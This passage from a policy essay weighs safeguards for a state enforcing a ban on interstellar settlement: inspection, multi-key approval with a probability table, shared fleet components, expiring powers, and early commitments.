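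A short list also limits the harm if the promise lasts too long, because everything not on it remains permitted. But it leaves out gradual entrenchment and any technology nobody has yet imagined. States could add to the list later, but only while the enforcer still needed their agreement.

### The same rules and inspection

Another safeguard can be inferred from the nuclear powers' unequal treaty duties, though it is not part of Ord's or MacAskill's plans. The enforcer would accept the same ban on settlement as everyone else and let foreign inspectors examine its ships. Some of its rules would still have to differ, because it would have long-range ships that others lacked. Inspectors would therefore have to watch it more closely than anyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty subjects the nuclear powers to less inspection than other members.

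Inspectors could count the people and machinery aboard each patrol ship and publish what they found. They would be most useful against a secret settlement mission, since a ship without equipment for a colony is much less threatening. Inspection would not make the promise irrevocable, because states can change an inspection agreement. It also only gives a warning. The journey to the nearest star would take 42 years, so other states would have decades to react, but they could do nothing with that time if the enforcer owned all the fast ships.

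### Several holders of the keys

Bostrom proposes that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties to operate. By inference, a similar requirement could apply to ships. Nine states might each hold a key, and the enforcer would need some of the keys to send a ship out of the solar system or lift the ban.

The number of keys required determines which mistake is more likely. Suppose the enforcer has a 20 per cent chance of bribing or frightening any one state into approving something it shouldn't, and each state has an 80 per cent chance of approving a wise change.

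| Keys required, out of nine | Chance that a bad request succeeds | Chance that a wise request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 7 | 0.03 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 9 | Less than 0.0001 per cent | 87 per cent |

Requiring all nine keys almost eliminates abuse but makes the promise nearly permanent. Seven might be reasonable for an act as final as settlement, since a mistaken refusal only delays it until the states vote again. But the enforcer could also keep asking, so the rules would have to limit how often it could repeat a request.

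The calculation assumes that the nine states decide independently. If a single threat would sway all of them, the chance of a bad approval is 20 per cent no matter how many keys the rule requires. The key-holders would need to differ in what they depend on, and some should not depend on the enforcer at all. They would also need to watch one another, because having nine guardians adds no protection if all of them are corrupt.

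### Dispersing the capability

Giving others a key to the enforcer's systems is useful only if the enforcer cannot build systems that the key doesn't control. To stop one group from seizing power within a country, *How to make the future better* recommends spreading control over military AI by buying it from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and letting third parties see enough to spot trouble. Between countries, the same reasoning would favour several separately controlled fleets, so that the others could resist an enforcer that broke its word. Schliesser's interest in institutions that prevent empire is consistent with this approach.

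But every additional fleet is another possible violator. If five states each have a 1 per cent chance per century of using their ships to settle, the chance that at least one does so in a given century is almost 5 per cent. The extra fleets are worth that risk if the other four states can undo a breach, but not if the first breach is irreversible.

Dividing the parts of one fleet among several states would be safer. One state could make the engines, another the fuel and a third the navigation systems, with crews from all three. No state could then send a ship alone, and the three could agree to lift the ban without having to dismantle anything. This proposal is also an inference, and it depends on each part being hard to copy. A technologically advanced enforcer might learn to make the others' components within a few years.

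### Expiry dates

Hanson's phrase about limited times hints at giving the arrangement an end date. If the ban on settlement itself expired, every state would have a reason to prepare ships for that day, and the last years of the reflection period could turn into a race. It would be better for the enforcer's special powers to expire unless most of the key-holders voted to renew them, while the ban stayed in force with its own, slower procedure for change.

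Requiring renewal would give weaker states leverage, which the non-nuclear states had until 1995, when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. However, an enforcer could refuse to disband its fleet when the treaty expired. The expiry would therefore need to be physically enforced, for example through fuel that other states supply for ten years at a time, or controls that stop working without a fresh authorisation, as with the proposed AI chips. An emergency near the expiry date would still put pressure on everyone to renew, and repeated renewals could make a temporary power permanent.

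### Promising before the lead is secure

MacAskill wants people to assure everyone early that value lock-in is not an option. He argues that if they believed this, they would feel less pressure to win the race to build advanced AI, and less temptation to neglect safety or use military force to stay ahead. His argument also applies to a future enforcer. Other states can demand inspectors, keys and a share in the technology while the leader still needs their markets, scientists or consent.

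The drawback is that people know least at the beginning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the design of new global institutions enormously important, since a world constitution that faced no rivals and had AI to preserve it might last extremely long. A mistake in the first draft could last as long. The founders could reduce that risk by agreeing early about who may change the rules and by forbidding very few acts outright. They would also have to start the arrangement early. Otherwise, a state that promised to share control of its fleet later could build the fleet first, and once it could build, fuel and crew its ships alone, the others could no longer enforce the promise by withholding help.
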